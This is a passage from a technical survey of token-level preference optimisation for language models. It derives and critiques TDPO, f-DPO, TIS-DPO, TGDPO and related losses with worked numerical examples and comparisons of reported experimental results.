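A single step can't lower the expected reward. Zeng and colleagues prove that a new policy's expected reward is at least as high as the old policy's if its tokens have a non-negative average advantage under the old policy at every position. TDPO's target meets this condition, because the reference model scores zero on the objective and the maximum can't be lower. One could then value each token under $\pi^\dagger$, still penalising departures from the original reference model, and solve again. In a two-token task, this second round would reach $\pi^*$. TDPO instead uses the reference model's values throughout.

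With beta at 1, the loss is small, 1.22 against 1.24. It is much larger at 0.1, the default in the TDPO experiments. The optimum then produces aa with probability 0.9999 and earns almost exactly 2. TDPO's target still picks the first token at random, because the reference model's averages after a and b do not depend on beta, so it produces aa half the time and earns 1.5. In general, the two policies differ most where the rewards of the continuations vary widely compared with beta, because later choices matter most there.

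These are properties of the ideal solutions. An actual training run fits a network to limited data, usually stops early, and may end up near neither policy, so the figures do not show that DPO will beat TDPO in practice. They do show that TDPO solves a different problem, rather than solving DPO's original problem more precisely, token by token.

### What judgements of whole responses can determine

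Any reward for whole responses satisfies the assumption that token rewards add up to the reward of the response. The state contains the entire text so far, so the reward for a token can depend on everything before it. The assumption therefore does not require a reader's opinion of an essay to be a sum of separate opinions about its words. One can give zero to every token except the last and put the full reward there, as standard RLHF does with the learned reward.

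Treating a response's reward as a sum of token scores would restrict the model if each word had to have a fixed score. In the earlier film example, "very good" earns 4, "not bad" 3, "very bad" 0 and "not good" 1. The first two responses together use the same four words as the last two, so fixed scores for those words would have to add up to both 7 and 1, which is impossible. Neither token-level derivation needs fixed scores.

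The freedom that makes the assumption harmless also means that we cannot infer token rewards from preferences. In the two-token example, the first a could earn 0 and the second token 2 if it is a or 0 if it is b. The first a could equally earn 1, followed by 1 for a second a or −1 for b. Both assignments give each finished response the same total, so they imply the same preferences. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues show that one can choose any function $\Phi$ of the text so far and add $\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$ to each token's reward. These additions telescope, so if $\Phi$ is zero for finished responses, they change neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. Each family of token rewards that differ only by such additions includes the log-ratio as one member.

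A token's advantage is the change in expected total reward when that token is added, so it doesn't depend on how the total is divided among the tokens. The rewards of all complete responses determine the advantages, but only once we have chosen the policy that generates the rest of the text. In the comparison of aa with bb, three baseline policies divide the same reward gap among the tokens in three different ways.

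| | Best possible policy (regret) | KL-penalised optimum (DPO) | Reference model (TDPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of aa | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Second token of aa | 0 | 0.57 | 1 |
| First token of bb | −1 | −0.24 | 0 |
| Second token of bb | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Difference between totals** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

The whole difference counts as a loss at the first b when measured against the best possible policy, but as a gain at the second a when measured against the reference model. Neither reading is wrong, and no number of comparisons between finished responses could decide between them. A phrase such as "the token that made the response better" therefore has no definite meaning without a specified baseline.

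Even with the baseline settled, comparisons of a single pair of responses don't determine the policy. Suppose the only data are comparisons of aa with bb. DPO can fit them perfectly by raising the probability of a to 0.731 at the first position and leaving the second alone. It can fit them just as well by leaving the first position alone and raising the probability of a to 0.731 at the second, whichever token came first. Comparisons between aa and ab would separate these policies, because the first policy implies no preference between those responses while the second favours aa.

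Disagreement among labellers is useful here. Knox and colleagues prove that noiseless preferences can fail to determine the best policy when people compare segments by collected reward. For finished responses to one prompt, perfectly consistent labels would reveal which response is best, but not by how much. If aa had a reward of 4 instead of 2, it would still win every comparison, but the KL-penalised optimum would produce it with probability 0.89 instead of 0.53. We can infer the size of the gap only from the proportion of people who choose the weaker response, and only if the Bradley-Terry model describes their errors correctly.

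Real preference data are far from complete. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of a hundred tokens, while the Anthropic dialogue data contain 170,000 pairs, typically with one judgement each. How a trained model divides the credit among tokens therefore depends heavily on how the network generalises from one pair to another. If a word occurs equally often in preferred and rejected responses, training pushes its probability both up and down, and these effects may largely cancel. Words that occur mostly in rejected responses lose probability, which could explain why the planted errors stood out in the Reddit summaries. A harmless word that often appears in bad responses would also lose probability.

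## Token-level DPO and its per-token divergence term

When DPO lowers the probability of a token in a rejected response, that probability must move to other tokens, but the DPO loss does not depend directly on which ones. TDPO's loss does, because it adds a term that compares the policy's whole next-token distribution with the reference model's at every position of both the preferred and rejected responses.

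### The sequential KL divergence

For a prompt $x$ and a given response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the sequential KL divergence is the sum of the next-token divergences along that response. TDPO uses the forward direction:

$$D_{\text{SeqKL}}(x,y;\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid[x,y^{<t}])\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid[x,y^{<t}])\big)$$

The response only supplies the contexts. At each position, the calculation covers the whole vocabulary, including words that the response doesn't contain. In the earlier three-word example, policy A gives "good" a probability of 0.97 and "fine" 0.01 after "The film was", while the reference model gives each of them 0.49. That position adds 1.57 to the sum, whichever word comes next in the response.

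The sequential KL, averaged over responses sampled from the reference model, equals the forward KL between the two models' distributions over whole responses. In the earlier two-token example, TDPO's target policy has a sequential KL of 0.43 on responses that begin with a and 0 on those that begin with b. The reference model generates each kind half the time, so the forward KL over whole responses is 0.22. In training, however, the responses come from a fixed data set, so the sequential KL of a pair measures how far the policy has moved on those two responses, which may differ from how far it has moved on the responses it now generates.

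Zeng and colleagues first used sequential KL to examine ordinary DPO. They trained a model on film reviews and tracked the sequential KL on the preferred and rejected responses. It grew much faster on the rejected ones, and the gap kept widening. They suggest that DPO's reverse KL constraint may be responsible. A simpler explanation may be that DPO mostly changes the likelihood of rejected responses. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a widely used training library, DPO typically widens the gap between two responses by making the rejected one less likely, and less often by making the preferred one more likely. If so, the next-token distributions along rejected responses will probably change most too.

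### Why TDPO1 favours divergence on the preferred response

The first loss, TDPO1, fits the token-level preference formula to the labellers' choices by maximum likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO1}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(u-\delta)\big]$$

As before, $u$ is DPO's difference in implicit reward, and $\delta$ is beta times the sequential KL on the rejected response minus beta times that on the preferred one. Grouping the terms by response makes the signs easier to see:

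$$u-\delta=\beta\Big[\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+D_{\text{SeqKL}}(x,y_w)\Big]-\beta\Big[\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+D_{\text{SeqKL}}(x,y_l)\Big]$$

The divergence on the preferred response has a plus sign, so the loss falls as the policy moves further from the reference model along that response, which is strange for a method meant to control divergence.

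The sign of the divergence term follows from the baseline in the derivation. This baseline is the average log-ratio under the reference model, which equals the negative of the forward KL. A policy can therefore raise the score of a preferred token either by making the token more likely or by lowering the average log-ratio.

Suppose "good" is the preferred word after "The film was". Under policy A, its log-ratio is 0.68 and the forward KL is 1.57, for a score of 2.26. If the policy then cuts the probability of "fine" from 0.01 to 0.0001 and gives the difference to "good", the log-ratio of "good" barely changes, from 0.68 to 0.69, but the forward KL rises to 3.82 and the score doubles to 4.52. Almost all of the gain comes from suppressing "fine", a sensible word that the labeller never saw.

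The gradient of TDPO1 has the same structure as DPO's, a weight times a direction:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO1}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\sigma(-u+\delta)\,(\nabla_\theta u-\nabla_\theta\delta)\big]$$

Zeng and colleagues point out two effects of $\delta$ when it is positive, which happens when the divergence is larger on the rejected response than on the preferred one. The pair gets a larger weight, and the direction $-\nabla_\theta\delta$ narrows the difference by lowering the divergence on the rejected response and raising it on the preferred one. They want the lower divergence on the rejected response but not the higher divergence on the preferred one. They argue that widening the gap between a preferred token and its baseline speeds up training, but they prefer stable training to fast training.

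### The stopped gradient and alpha

The second loss, TDPO2, makes two changes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO2}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(u-\alpha\,\delta_2)\big],\qquad \delta_2=\beta D_{\text{SeqKL}}(x,y_l)-\mathrm{sg}\big(\beta D_{\text{SeqKL}}(x,y_w)\big)$$

The stop-gradient operator, sg, leaves a value unchanged but treats it as a constant in the gradient computation. The divergence on the preferred response therefore still affects the weight of each pair, but training no longer pushes it upward. The coefficient $\alpha$ scales the whole divergence term.

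The effect is easiest to follow in the model's logits. Let $p(z)$ be the policy's probability for token $z$ at some position and $q(z)$ the reference model's, and let $\mathbf{1}$ be 1 for the token that the response contains and 0 for all others. Raising the logit of $z$ changes $\log p$ of the response's token at the rate $\mathbf{1}-p(z)$ and the forward KL at the rate $p(z)-q(z)$. Each training step then pushes the logits in these directions, apart from beta and the pair's weight:

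| Loss | On the preferred response | On the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\mathbf{1}-p(z)$ | $p(z)-\mathbf{1}$ |
| TDPO1 | $\mathbf{1}-q(z)$ | $q(z)-\mathbf{1}$ |
| TDPO2 | $\mathbf{1}-p(z)$ | $(1-\alpha)\,p(z)+\alpha\,q(z)-\mathbf{1}$ |

TDPO1 therefore uses the reference model's probabilities where DPO uses the policy's own. Policy A already strongly favours "good", so when "good" is the preferred token, DPO raises its logit by only 0.03 and lowers the logit of "fine" by 0.01. TDPO1 still raises "good" by 0.51 and lowers "fine" by 0.49. It keeps lowering "fine" at the rate set by the reference model, however rare the word becomes under the policy.

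On rejected responses the same substitution is helpful. If "purple" is the rejected word, all three losses lower its logit by 0.98. DPO raises "good" by 0.97 and "fine" by 0.01, so the word that already dominates gains still more. TDPO1 raises both by 0.49. TDPO2 with $\alpha=0.5$ lies halfway between, with 0.73 for "good" and 0.25 for "fine". This supports the decision to keep the gradient on the rejected response and stop it on the preferred one. (These are direct effects at one position. In a real network every update also changes predictions elsewhere.)

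The stopped gradient also gives TDPO2 a real penalty on divergence, which TDPO1 lacks. TDPO1's loss depends on the two divergences only through their difference, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. If labellers split evenly between two responses and the policy's margin $u-\delta$ is zero, the TDPO1 updates cancel exactly, no matter how far the policy has moved from the reference model along both responses. Under TDPO2 the preference parts of the updates cancel too, but each response is the rejected one half of the time, and each time the update reduces its forward KL. The net effect is to pull the policy towards the reference model on both responses.

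The weight that scales the rest of the update also scales this penalty. Once the policy fits a pair with a margin of 3, the weight has fallen to 0.05, so the penalty contributes very little to the update.

### The cost in theory

Unlike TDPO1, TDPO2 is not the likelihood of a preference model that follows from stated assumptions. With $\alpha=0.5$, its formula gives the wrong probabilities even for TDPO's target policy. In the two-token example, the true probability of preferring aa to bb is 0.731. The target policy's log-ratios differ by 0.57, and adding half of the 0.43 divergence term gives a margin of 0.78 and a probability of 0.686. Training therefore tends to move the policy away from the one that the derivation identified as optimal.

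Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives TDPO2 the same loss value as TDPO1, but the gradients still differ. In general, no fixed function has TDPO2's update as its gradient, because the divergence on the preferred response changes the size of the step without contributing to its direction. The algorithm can still be run, and many useful training methods have no stronger justification. But Zeng and colleagues' proof of equivalence with the Bradley-Terry model supports TDPO1, not TDPO2, so the case for TDPO2 has to rest on the gradient argument and on experiments.

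### One pair in numbers

Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred response and −5 for the rejected one. The sequential KL is 3 for the preferred response and 8 for the rejected one. Then $u=0.1\times(2+5)=0.7$ and $\delta=0.1\times(8-3)=0.5$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the three losses have the following values.

| | DPO | TDPO1 | TDPO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
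| Loss | 0.403 | 0.598 | 0.493 |
| Gradient weight | 0.332 | 0.450 | 0.389 |
| Push on each log-probability | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.039 |
| Push to raise the preferred response's KL | 0 | 0.045 | 0 |
| Push to lower the rejected response's KL | 0 | 0.045 | 0.019 |

The higher TDPO losses reflect a lower implied probability of the labeller's choice, which is 0.55 under TDPO1 and 0.67 under DPO. They don't mean that TDPO trains a worse model, since each loss has its own scale.

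The divergence term raises the weight, as the fourth row shows, so TDPO also pushes harder on the log-probabilities themselves. If the two divergences stayed at 3 and 8, the gap between the log-ratios would have to grow from 7 to 12 before TDPO1 reached the loss that DPO has now. Whether the extra term slows the policy's departure from the reference model depends on which is stronger, this push or the one on the divergences, and we can only find that out from training runs.

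*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026), a comparison of DPO variants, gives the same weight. Its table lists the derivative of TDPO's loss with respect to the margin before multiplication by beta, which comes to −0.045 for TDPO1 here. This derivative is the same whether or not the loss has a stopped gradient, because it leaves out how the margin changes with the model's parameters.

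### Algorithm and computing cost

For each batch of pairs, the training program

1. runs both responses through the policy and through the reference model, and keeps the full next-token distributions at every position;
2. looks up the log-ratio of each token that the response contains, and adds these up;
3. computes the forward KL over the vocabulary at each position, and adds these up too;
4. combines the four sums, two per response, into the chosen loss and updates the policy.

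By default, Zeng and colleagues use a batch size of 64, a beta of 0.1, an alpha of 0.5 and a learning rate that rises to 0.000005 over the first 150 steps.

The PyTorch listing in the paper's appendix should be checked against the formulas before reuse. As printed, it omits the sum over positions in steps 2 and 3 and applies the logistic function to each position separately. This would compare the tenth token of one response with the tenth token of the other, which is a different loss. The listing also has no mask to exclude the prompt and padding.

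Step 3 makes TDPO more demanding to run than DPO. For a response of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, each model produces ten million probabilities. DPO computes them too but uses only the 200 for the response's own tokens, so a DPO user can run the reference model once before training and store a single number per response. Doing the same for TDPO would mean storing all ten million, so in practice the reference model has to stay in memory and run alongside the policy.

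*Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proposes a constraint that needs less computation. Its method, FPO, uses a separate network called a sparse autoencoder to extract a small number of features from inside the two models, and compares those instead of the models' output distributions. The paper reports results at least as good as with sequential KL, using 17.6 per cent less computation than TDPO2. The measurement comes from a competing method's paper, but it suggests that TDPO2's overhead is noticeable without being prohibitive.

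### Film reviews

The 2024 experiments used models that were small even then. The first trained GPT-2 Large to continue the opening of an IMDb film review in a positive tone. The reference model was a public version of GPT-2 Large fine-tuned on IMDb. A separate sentiment classifier scored the continuations, which gave Zeng and colleagues a reward they could measure directly. They evaluated each method every 100 training steps and plotted average reward against average sequential KL from the reference model.

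Both versions of TDPO achieved higher reward than DPO at a given divergence, and TDPO2 did better than TDPO1. The divergence curves matched the gradient argument. Under DPO, divergence grew faster on rejected responses than on preferred ones. TDPO1 tended to increase the divergence on preferred responses, and TDPO2 kept the divergences on preferred and rejected responses closer together.

Zeng and colleagues also tried $\alpha$ values of 1, 1.5, 2 and 5. They found that higher values made the reward hard to improve, and settled on 0.5 for the remaining experiments. The table of logit pushes suggests that a high $\alpha$ makes returning to the reference model more important than fitting the preference. With $\alpha=5$ and "purple" as the rejected word, TDPO2 lowers the logit of "good" by 1.43 under policy A, more than the 0.98 by which it lowers the logit of "purple".

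This is the cleanest experiment because the reward is known. But the paper reports the results only as curves, for one model on a simple task. Which direction of KL the main plots show is also unclear. Their captions give the formula for the forward KL, but an appendix adds a second set of plots labelled "forward KL", which suggests that the first set shows the reverse KL. If the main plots show the forward KL, the comparison somewhat favours TDPO2, because its loss directly penalises a forward KL and DPO's doesn't.

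### Dialogue and the meaning of accuracy

The second experiment used Pythia 2.8B and the Anthropic dialogue data. The reference model was Pythia fine-tuned on the preferred responses. Zeng and colleagues trained models with DPO, the two versions of TDPO, and f-DPO, an earlier method that replaces DPO's reverse KL with other divergences.

*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) derives f-DPO from the same objective as DPO, over whole responses. With most divergences other than reverse KL, the normalising term doesn't cancel in the obvious way. The paper solves this problem for divergences whose derivative is undefined when a response has probability zero. The optimal policy then gives every response some probability, so the constraint that probabilities can't be negative has no effect. The only unknown term left in the reward is a constant for each prompt, which cancels when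 two responses to the same prompt are compared. For forward KL, the reward is minus beta times $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)/\pi^*(y\mid x)$, plus that constant.

Unlike TDPO, f-DPO uses the forward KL as the penalty in the objective itself, and its loss needs only the probabilities of the two responses.

In the f-DPO loss with forward KL, making the preferred response more likely can add at most beta, or 0.1, to the margin, because its ratio $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ only falls from 1 towards 0, while making the rejected response less likely can add any amount. For the pair with log-ratios of +2 and −5, the margin would be 14.8, nearly all of it from the rejected response, and the loss would be practically zero. This may help to explain the method's low accuracy in the table below. The first two columns of figures come from the TDPO paper and the last from *Beyond Reverse KL*, which also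 used Pythia 2.8B on the Anthropic data.

| Method | Accuracy, 2024 | Entropy, 2024 | Accuracy, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-DPO with forward KL | 54.71% | 4.708 | 54.30% |
| DPO | 59.43% | 3.196 | 67.19% |
| TDPO1 | 60.08% | 4.727 | |
| TDPO2 | 67.33% | 4.915 | |

To measure entropy, Zeng and colleagues drew 25 responses per prompt, sampling only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95 per cent of the probability. Higher entropy means the model spreads its probability over more continuations, which Zeng and colleagues treat as diversity. TDPO2 comes first on both measures. But entropy does not distinguish varied good answers from varied bad ones, so it is informative only alongside a measure of quality.

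Accuracy is supposed to be that measure, and the paper describes it as "the accuracy of generated responses relative to chosen completions". It is unclear how a newly generated reply to an open question could be accurate relative to another reply. In work on DPO, accuracy usually means the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward, so guessing would give 50 per cent. If that is what the table reports, the model only ranked existing responses, and how well it ranks them does not necessarily predict how well it writes.

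For TDPO, the paper also doesn't specify whether it scored a response by its log-ratio alone or by its log-ratio plus the sequential KL, and the choice can change the ranking. If the preferred response has a log-ratio of −1 and a sequential KL of 3, and the dispreferred response has a log-ratio of −3 and a sequential KL of 8, the log-ratios alone rank the preferred response first. Adding the sequential KLs gives scores of 2 and 5, which wrongly rank the dispreferred response first.

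In the last column, the two papers agree closely on f-DPO with forward KL, but Wang and colleagues report 67.19 per cent for ordinary DPO, almost eight points more than the TDPO paper's DPO baseline and practically the same as its result for TDPO2. Every accuracy in their table is a whole number of 256ths (67.19 per cent is 172 out of 256), which suggests a test on 256 pairs and a standard error of about three points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The experiments may have differed in training time or in the definitions used. TDPO2's eight-point lead over DPO could largely be due to a weak baseline, and it shouldn't count as an established advantage without a replication. Comparing entropies doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because Wang and colleagues report theirs on a different scale, with 12.25 for DPO and 13.01 for forward KL.

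A smaller uncertainty is how much of TDPO2's seven-point accuracy gain over TDPO1 came from the stopped gradient and how much came from cutting alpha from an implicit 1 to 0.5. The dialogue results don't separate the two changes.

### GPT-4 as judge

Zeng and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the models' replies with the preferred responses in the test data. At a sampling temperature of 0.75, DPO and both versions of TDPO won at least half of these comparisons. The last test used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended, multi-turn questions in eight fields. GPT-4 was again the judge, and its judgements agree with people's more than 80 per cent of the time. The test compared the models from the dialogue experiment, with at most 512 new tokens per reply, and a model trained with PPO on a public reward model. TDPO2 had a higher win rate than each of the others.

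These comparisons are based on text the models wrote, so they are closer to what a user would care about than the accuracy figures are, and the doubt about what accuracy means doesn't affect them. But the paper shows the win rates only in charts and gives no numbers in the text, and a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on single-turn dialogue is poorly suited to multi-turn questions.

A model can be more accurate than another and still have its replies judged worse. When Wang and colleagues compared their own models on MT-Bench, DPO with reverse KL lost to a version with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a compromise between the two directions of KL, although reverse KL had been slightly more accurate on the Anthropic data (67.19 per cent against 66.80). That accuracy gap is a single pair out of 256, so the result is hardly a reversal, but it does show that a small lead in accuracy reveals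 little about the quality of the replies.

### Later uses of the loss

Later methods have applied the divergence term to other tasks. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025), for instance, uses TDPO as part of the background for an unlearning method, which removes chosen information from a trained model.

A more direct adaptation comes from Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, who train models that answer questions about images. Such models often describe objects that aren't in the picture. CHiP combines four terms. One is ordinary DPO on whole responses, and another gives extra weight to the phrases that differ between a faulty description and its correction. The third compares the same response given the right image and a corrupted one. The last is a token-level term modelled on TDPO2, with a weight of 0.1:

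$$\mathrm{sg}\big(\beta D_{\text{SeqKL}}(y_w)\big)-\beta D_{\text{SeqKL}}(y_l)$$

TDPO2 puts its divergence term inside the logistic function, where its effect fades as the policy fits a pair. CHiP adds the term directly to the loss, so its weight stays constant. CHiP also gives the term a different sign, and minimising the loss as printed would increase the divergence on the rejected response, the opposite of what TDPO2 does. Since forward KL has no upper limit, the term could decrease without limit. The sign may be a misprint, which could be checked in the code that Fu and colleagues have published.

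On Object HalBench, a test for invented objects, CHiP reduced hallucinations relative to DPO by 52.7 per cent with Muffin (13 billion parameters) and by 55.5 per cent with LLaVA-1.6 (7 billion). Both models were trained on 5,000 pairs. CHiP adds three things to the original DPO loss, and two of them are unrelated to sequential KL, so these figures are not evidence that the token-level term itself helps.

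*Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines TDPO's sequential KL with greater weight on high-loss pairs. The method, KLTDPO, is for pairs of plans that may differ only in one goal, the order of two steps or a priority score.

The two TDPO losses also treat shared text of this kind differently. Where two plans have the same opening, each model has the same context and makes the same predictions for both, so the log-ratios and divergences at those positions cancel. Under TDPO1 (and DPO), the opening therefore has no direct effect on training. Under TDPO2, the divergences still cancel in value, but only the rejected copy contributes a gradient, which pulls the policy back towards the reference model at every shared position. This is probably useful when the shared steps are correct and the reference model already writes them well, but it also preserves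 the reference model's mistakes when it writes them poorly. *SparsePO* (2024) starts from the same token-level objective but loosens the constraint at some positions, on the grounds that only a few tokens decide a preference.

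## Methods that give tokens unequal weight

TDPO adds a divergence term to the DPO loss, but it still counts every token's log-ratio equally. Several later methods give each token its own weight $\omega_t$, on the grounds that some tokens matter more to a preference than others. In most of them, the loss is still $-\log\sigma(m)$, with the margin

$$m=\beta\sum_t \omega_t^{w}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w^t\mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w^t\mid s_t^w)}-\beta\sum_t \omega_t^{l}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l^t\mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l^t\mid s_t^l)}$$

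Setting all the weights to 1 gives DPO.

In the film example from the first section, "not bad" has a reward of 3 and "very bad" a reward of 0, so most people prefer "not bad". But "not" is the worse opening, with an advantage of −0.6 against +0.4 for "very". DPO raises the probability of both words in the preferred response and lowers the probability of both words in the other, so on this pair it reinforces the worse opening, which a perfect weighting scheme would avoid.

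A large weight increases a token's gradient during training, but it also means that a smaller log-ratio is enough to produce a given margin. Suppose two tokens have weights of 1.5 and 0.5, beta is 1 and the margin has to reach 1. If each log-ratio moves in proportion to its gradient, they end up at 0.6 and 0.2, and the heavier token has moved further. If the weight instead acts as a local beta in a KL-penalised objective, and each token contributes half the reward, the log-ratios should be 0.33 and 1, and the heavier token should stay closer to the reference model. Both solutions fit the preference equally well. Some of the papers below derive their weights from a KL-penalised objective of this kind, but gradient descent tends towards the first solution.

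### Contrast between two models

One way to tell good tokens from bad is to compare two language models, one inclined towards good responses and the other towards bad ones. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, use the log-ratio between two such models, $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$, as an estimate of a token's reward. The weight is

$$\omega_t=\exp\Big(\mu\cdot\mathrm{clamp}\Big(\log\frac{\pi^+(y^t\mid s_t)}{\pi^-(y^t\mid s_t)},\,-0.5,\,1.5\Big)\Big)$$

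where the clamp cuts off values outside the two limits. In preferred responses $\mu$ is 1, so good tokens count for more, with weights between 0.61 and 4.48. In rejected responses $\mu$ is −1, so bad tokens count for more, with weights between 0.22 and 1.65.

The exponential comes from importance sampling, which reweights samples from one distribution to stand in for samples from another. Liu and colleagues argue that equal weights would suit an ideal data set in which every next token had the same expected reward. They prove that dividing the real data set's probabilities by an exponential function of the token's reward can produce such a data set. The constants in that function depend on the context in the proof, but the experiments use the same constants everywhere.

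The full loss also contains a weighted sequential KL divergence. TIS-DPO differs from TDPO in more than its importance weights, although the paper describes it as TDPO with those weights added. It measures advantages under the optimal policy instead of the reference model. With equal weights, its advantage is beta times the log-ratio minus beta times the reverse KL, whereas TDPO adds the forward KL. TIS-DPO therefore has the side effect of rewarding divergence on the rejected response, while TDPO1 rewards it on the preferred one. The KL term has little effect in practice, since removing it reduced the share of safe responses in one test only from 96.7 to 95.3 per cent.

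The paper builds the contrasting models in three ways. The first takes the least compute and gives a single model two opposite prompts, such as "You are a harmless Assistant" and "You are a harmful Assistant". The second fine-tunes one model on the preferred responses and another on the rejected ones. The third runs DPO twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped, so the final model requires three DPO-style training runs in total.

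Liu and colleagues trained LLaMA 2 7B and Mistral 7B on two preference data sets about harmlessness and helpfulness, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Anthropic dialogue data. Llama Guard, a classifier, then judged the models' replies to harmful requests. With LLaMA 2 and the PKU data, 74.4 per cent of replies were safe after DPO, 75.9 per cent after TDPO, 89.6 per cent with token weights from fine-tuned models and 96.7 per cent with token weights from DPO models. GPT-4 preferred the last model's replies to the DPO model's 79 per cent of the time. Helpfulness rose only from 7.9 to 8.0.

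Weights estimated from prompts did no better than TDPO. They worked better on pairs that the model had generated itself, giving 68.3 per cent safe replies, against 49.8 per cent with DPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that prompts give poor estimates on text unlike the model's own.

These effects are large, but the results table needs checking. For LLaMA 2, the TDPO and prompt-based weights rows match in all eight scores other than the win rates. On the Anthropic data, LLaMA 2 and Mistral also have identical safety rates for the two stronger variants (81.4 and 92.6 per cent). These matches could be coincidences, but copying errors seem more likely.

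The ablation provides better evidence. With all weights set to 1, 74.9 per cent of replies were safe, about the same as with DPO. With random weights, the share fell to 21 per cent. According to the paper, the random weights range from $L = -0.5$ to $U = 1.5$. If so, about a quarter of them are negative and train their tokens in the wrong direction, which would explain much of the drop. Shuffling the estimated weights within each response would be a fairer control, because it would keep their sizes and remove only the information about which tokens matter.

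### A token reward from an earlier DPO run

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, need only one extra model, an ordinary DPO model trained on the same kind of data. They take its implicit token reward, $\hat r_t$, which is beta times its log-ratio, and use the weights

$$\omega_t^{w}=1+\alpha\,\hat r_t,\qquad \omega_t^{l}=1-\alpha\,\hat r_t$$

The positive constant $\alpha$ has to be small enough to keep the weights above zero. In the derivation, the weight multiplies beta, so that each token has its own limit on how far it may depart from the reference model. For each piece of text $s$, the optimal next-token distribution is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/(\beta\omega)}$, which gives the token's reward as

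$$r(s_t,y^t)=\beta\,\omega_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^t\mid s_t)}+\beta\,\omega_t\log Z(s_t)$$

As with TDPO, every position has its own normalising term, and these terms don't cancel between two responses. TDPO removes them by subtracting an average at each position, while Zhu and colleagues drop them. They state as a theorem that the logistic functions of $m+C$ and $m$, where $C$ collects all the normalising terms, have the same maxima and directions of ascent because $C$ doesn't depend on the policy being trained.

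This is true for a single label, but it does not justify the loss. If everyone prefers one response, the margin can grow without limit, so there is no finite maximum to preserve. A finite solution requires labels that disagree, and $C$ then determines where their opposing effects on the margin balance.

Dropping $C$ changes the target policy even when all weights are 1, as the earlier two-token example shows. If each response's whole reward is on its last token, $\log Z$ is 1.43 after a and 1 after b, so $C$ is 0.43 for aa against bb. If 73.1 per cent of labellers prefer aa, the loss with $C$ is smallest at $m=0.57$, and the loss without it at $m=1$. Trained without $C$ on comparisons of all four responses, the policy would produce aa with probability 0.534, instead of the 0.440 given by the solution to the token-level problem. This change is harmless with equal weights, because the loss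 is then the DPO loss and 0.534 is the optimum of DPO's own objective. No such result supports the loss when the weights are unequal.

Another problem is that a token's weight depends on whether its response won, so the two responses' chances of winning may not add up to 100 per cent. Suppose beta times the log-ratio is 1 for one single-token response and −1 for another, and $\alpha\hat r$ is 0.5 and −0.5 respectively. The formula then gives the first response a 95 per cent chance of winning and the second a 27 per cent chance, a total of 122 per cent. The weights in TIS-DPO also depend on the label. Both methods are best seen as heuristics for distributing the gradient and should be judged by their results.

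On the test pair, both methods distribute it sensibly. The table uses the true advantages as token rewards, with $\alpha=0.5$ for TGDPO.

| Token | Advantage | DPO weight | TIS-DPO weight | TGDPO weight | Direct push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" (preferred) | −0.6 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.70 | up |
| "bad" after "not" (preferred) | +1.0 | 1 | 2.72 | 1.50 | up |
| "very" (rejected) | +0.4 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | down |
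| "bad" after "very" (rejected) | −3.0 | 1 | 1.65 | 2.50 | down |

Both methods shift weight to the second words, where the real difference lies. But all the weights are positive, so the probability of "not" still rises and that of "very" still falls. Under Zhu and colleagues' own gradient formula, a weight below 1 only slows the rise in probability of a bad token in a preferred response, although they state that it would progressively lower that probability.

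In practice, the weights may be much closer to 1 than in the table. The paper's best results use $\alpha=0.5$ and a DPO model trained with a beta of 0.01. If that model had doubled a token's probability, the token's weight would be $1+0.5\times0.01\times0.69$, or 1.003. Weights this close to 1 could not produce a visible difference from DPO, yet the paper reports that training converges faster as $\alpha$ rises from 0.5 to 2. The code may scale the token reward differently from the printed formula.

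### TGDPO's results and the MT-Bench unit

Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B. Each model generated five responses to each prompt from UltraFeedback, a public preference collection, and the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest formed a pair. They tested the models on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Like MT-Bench, the last two consist of open-ended requests, and a judge model compares the answers with those of a version of GPT-4.

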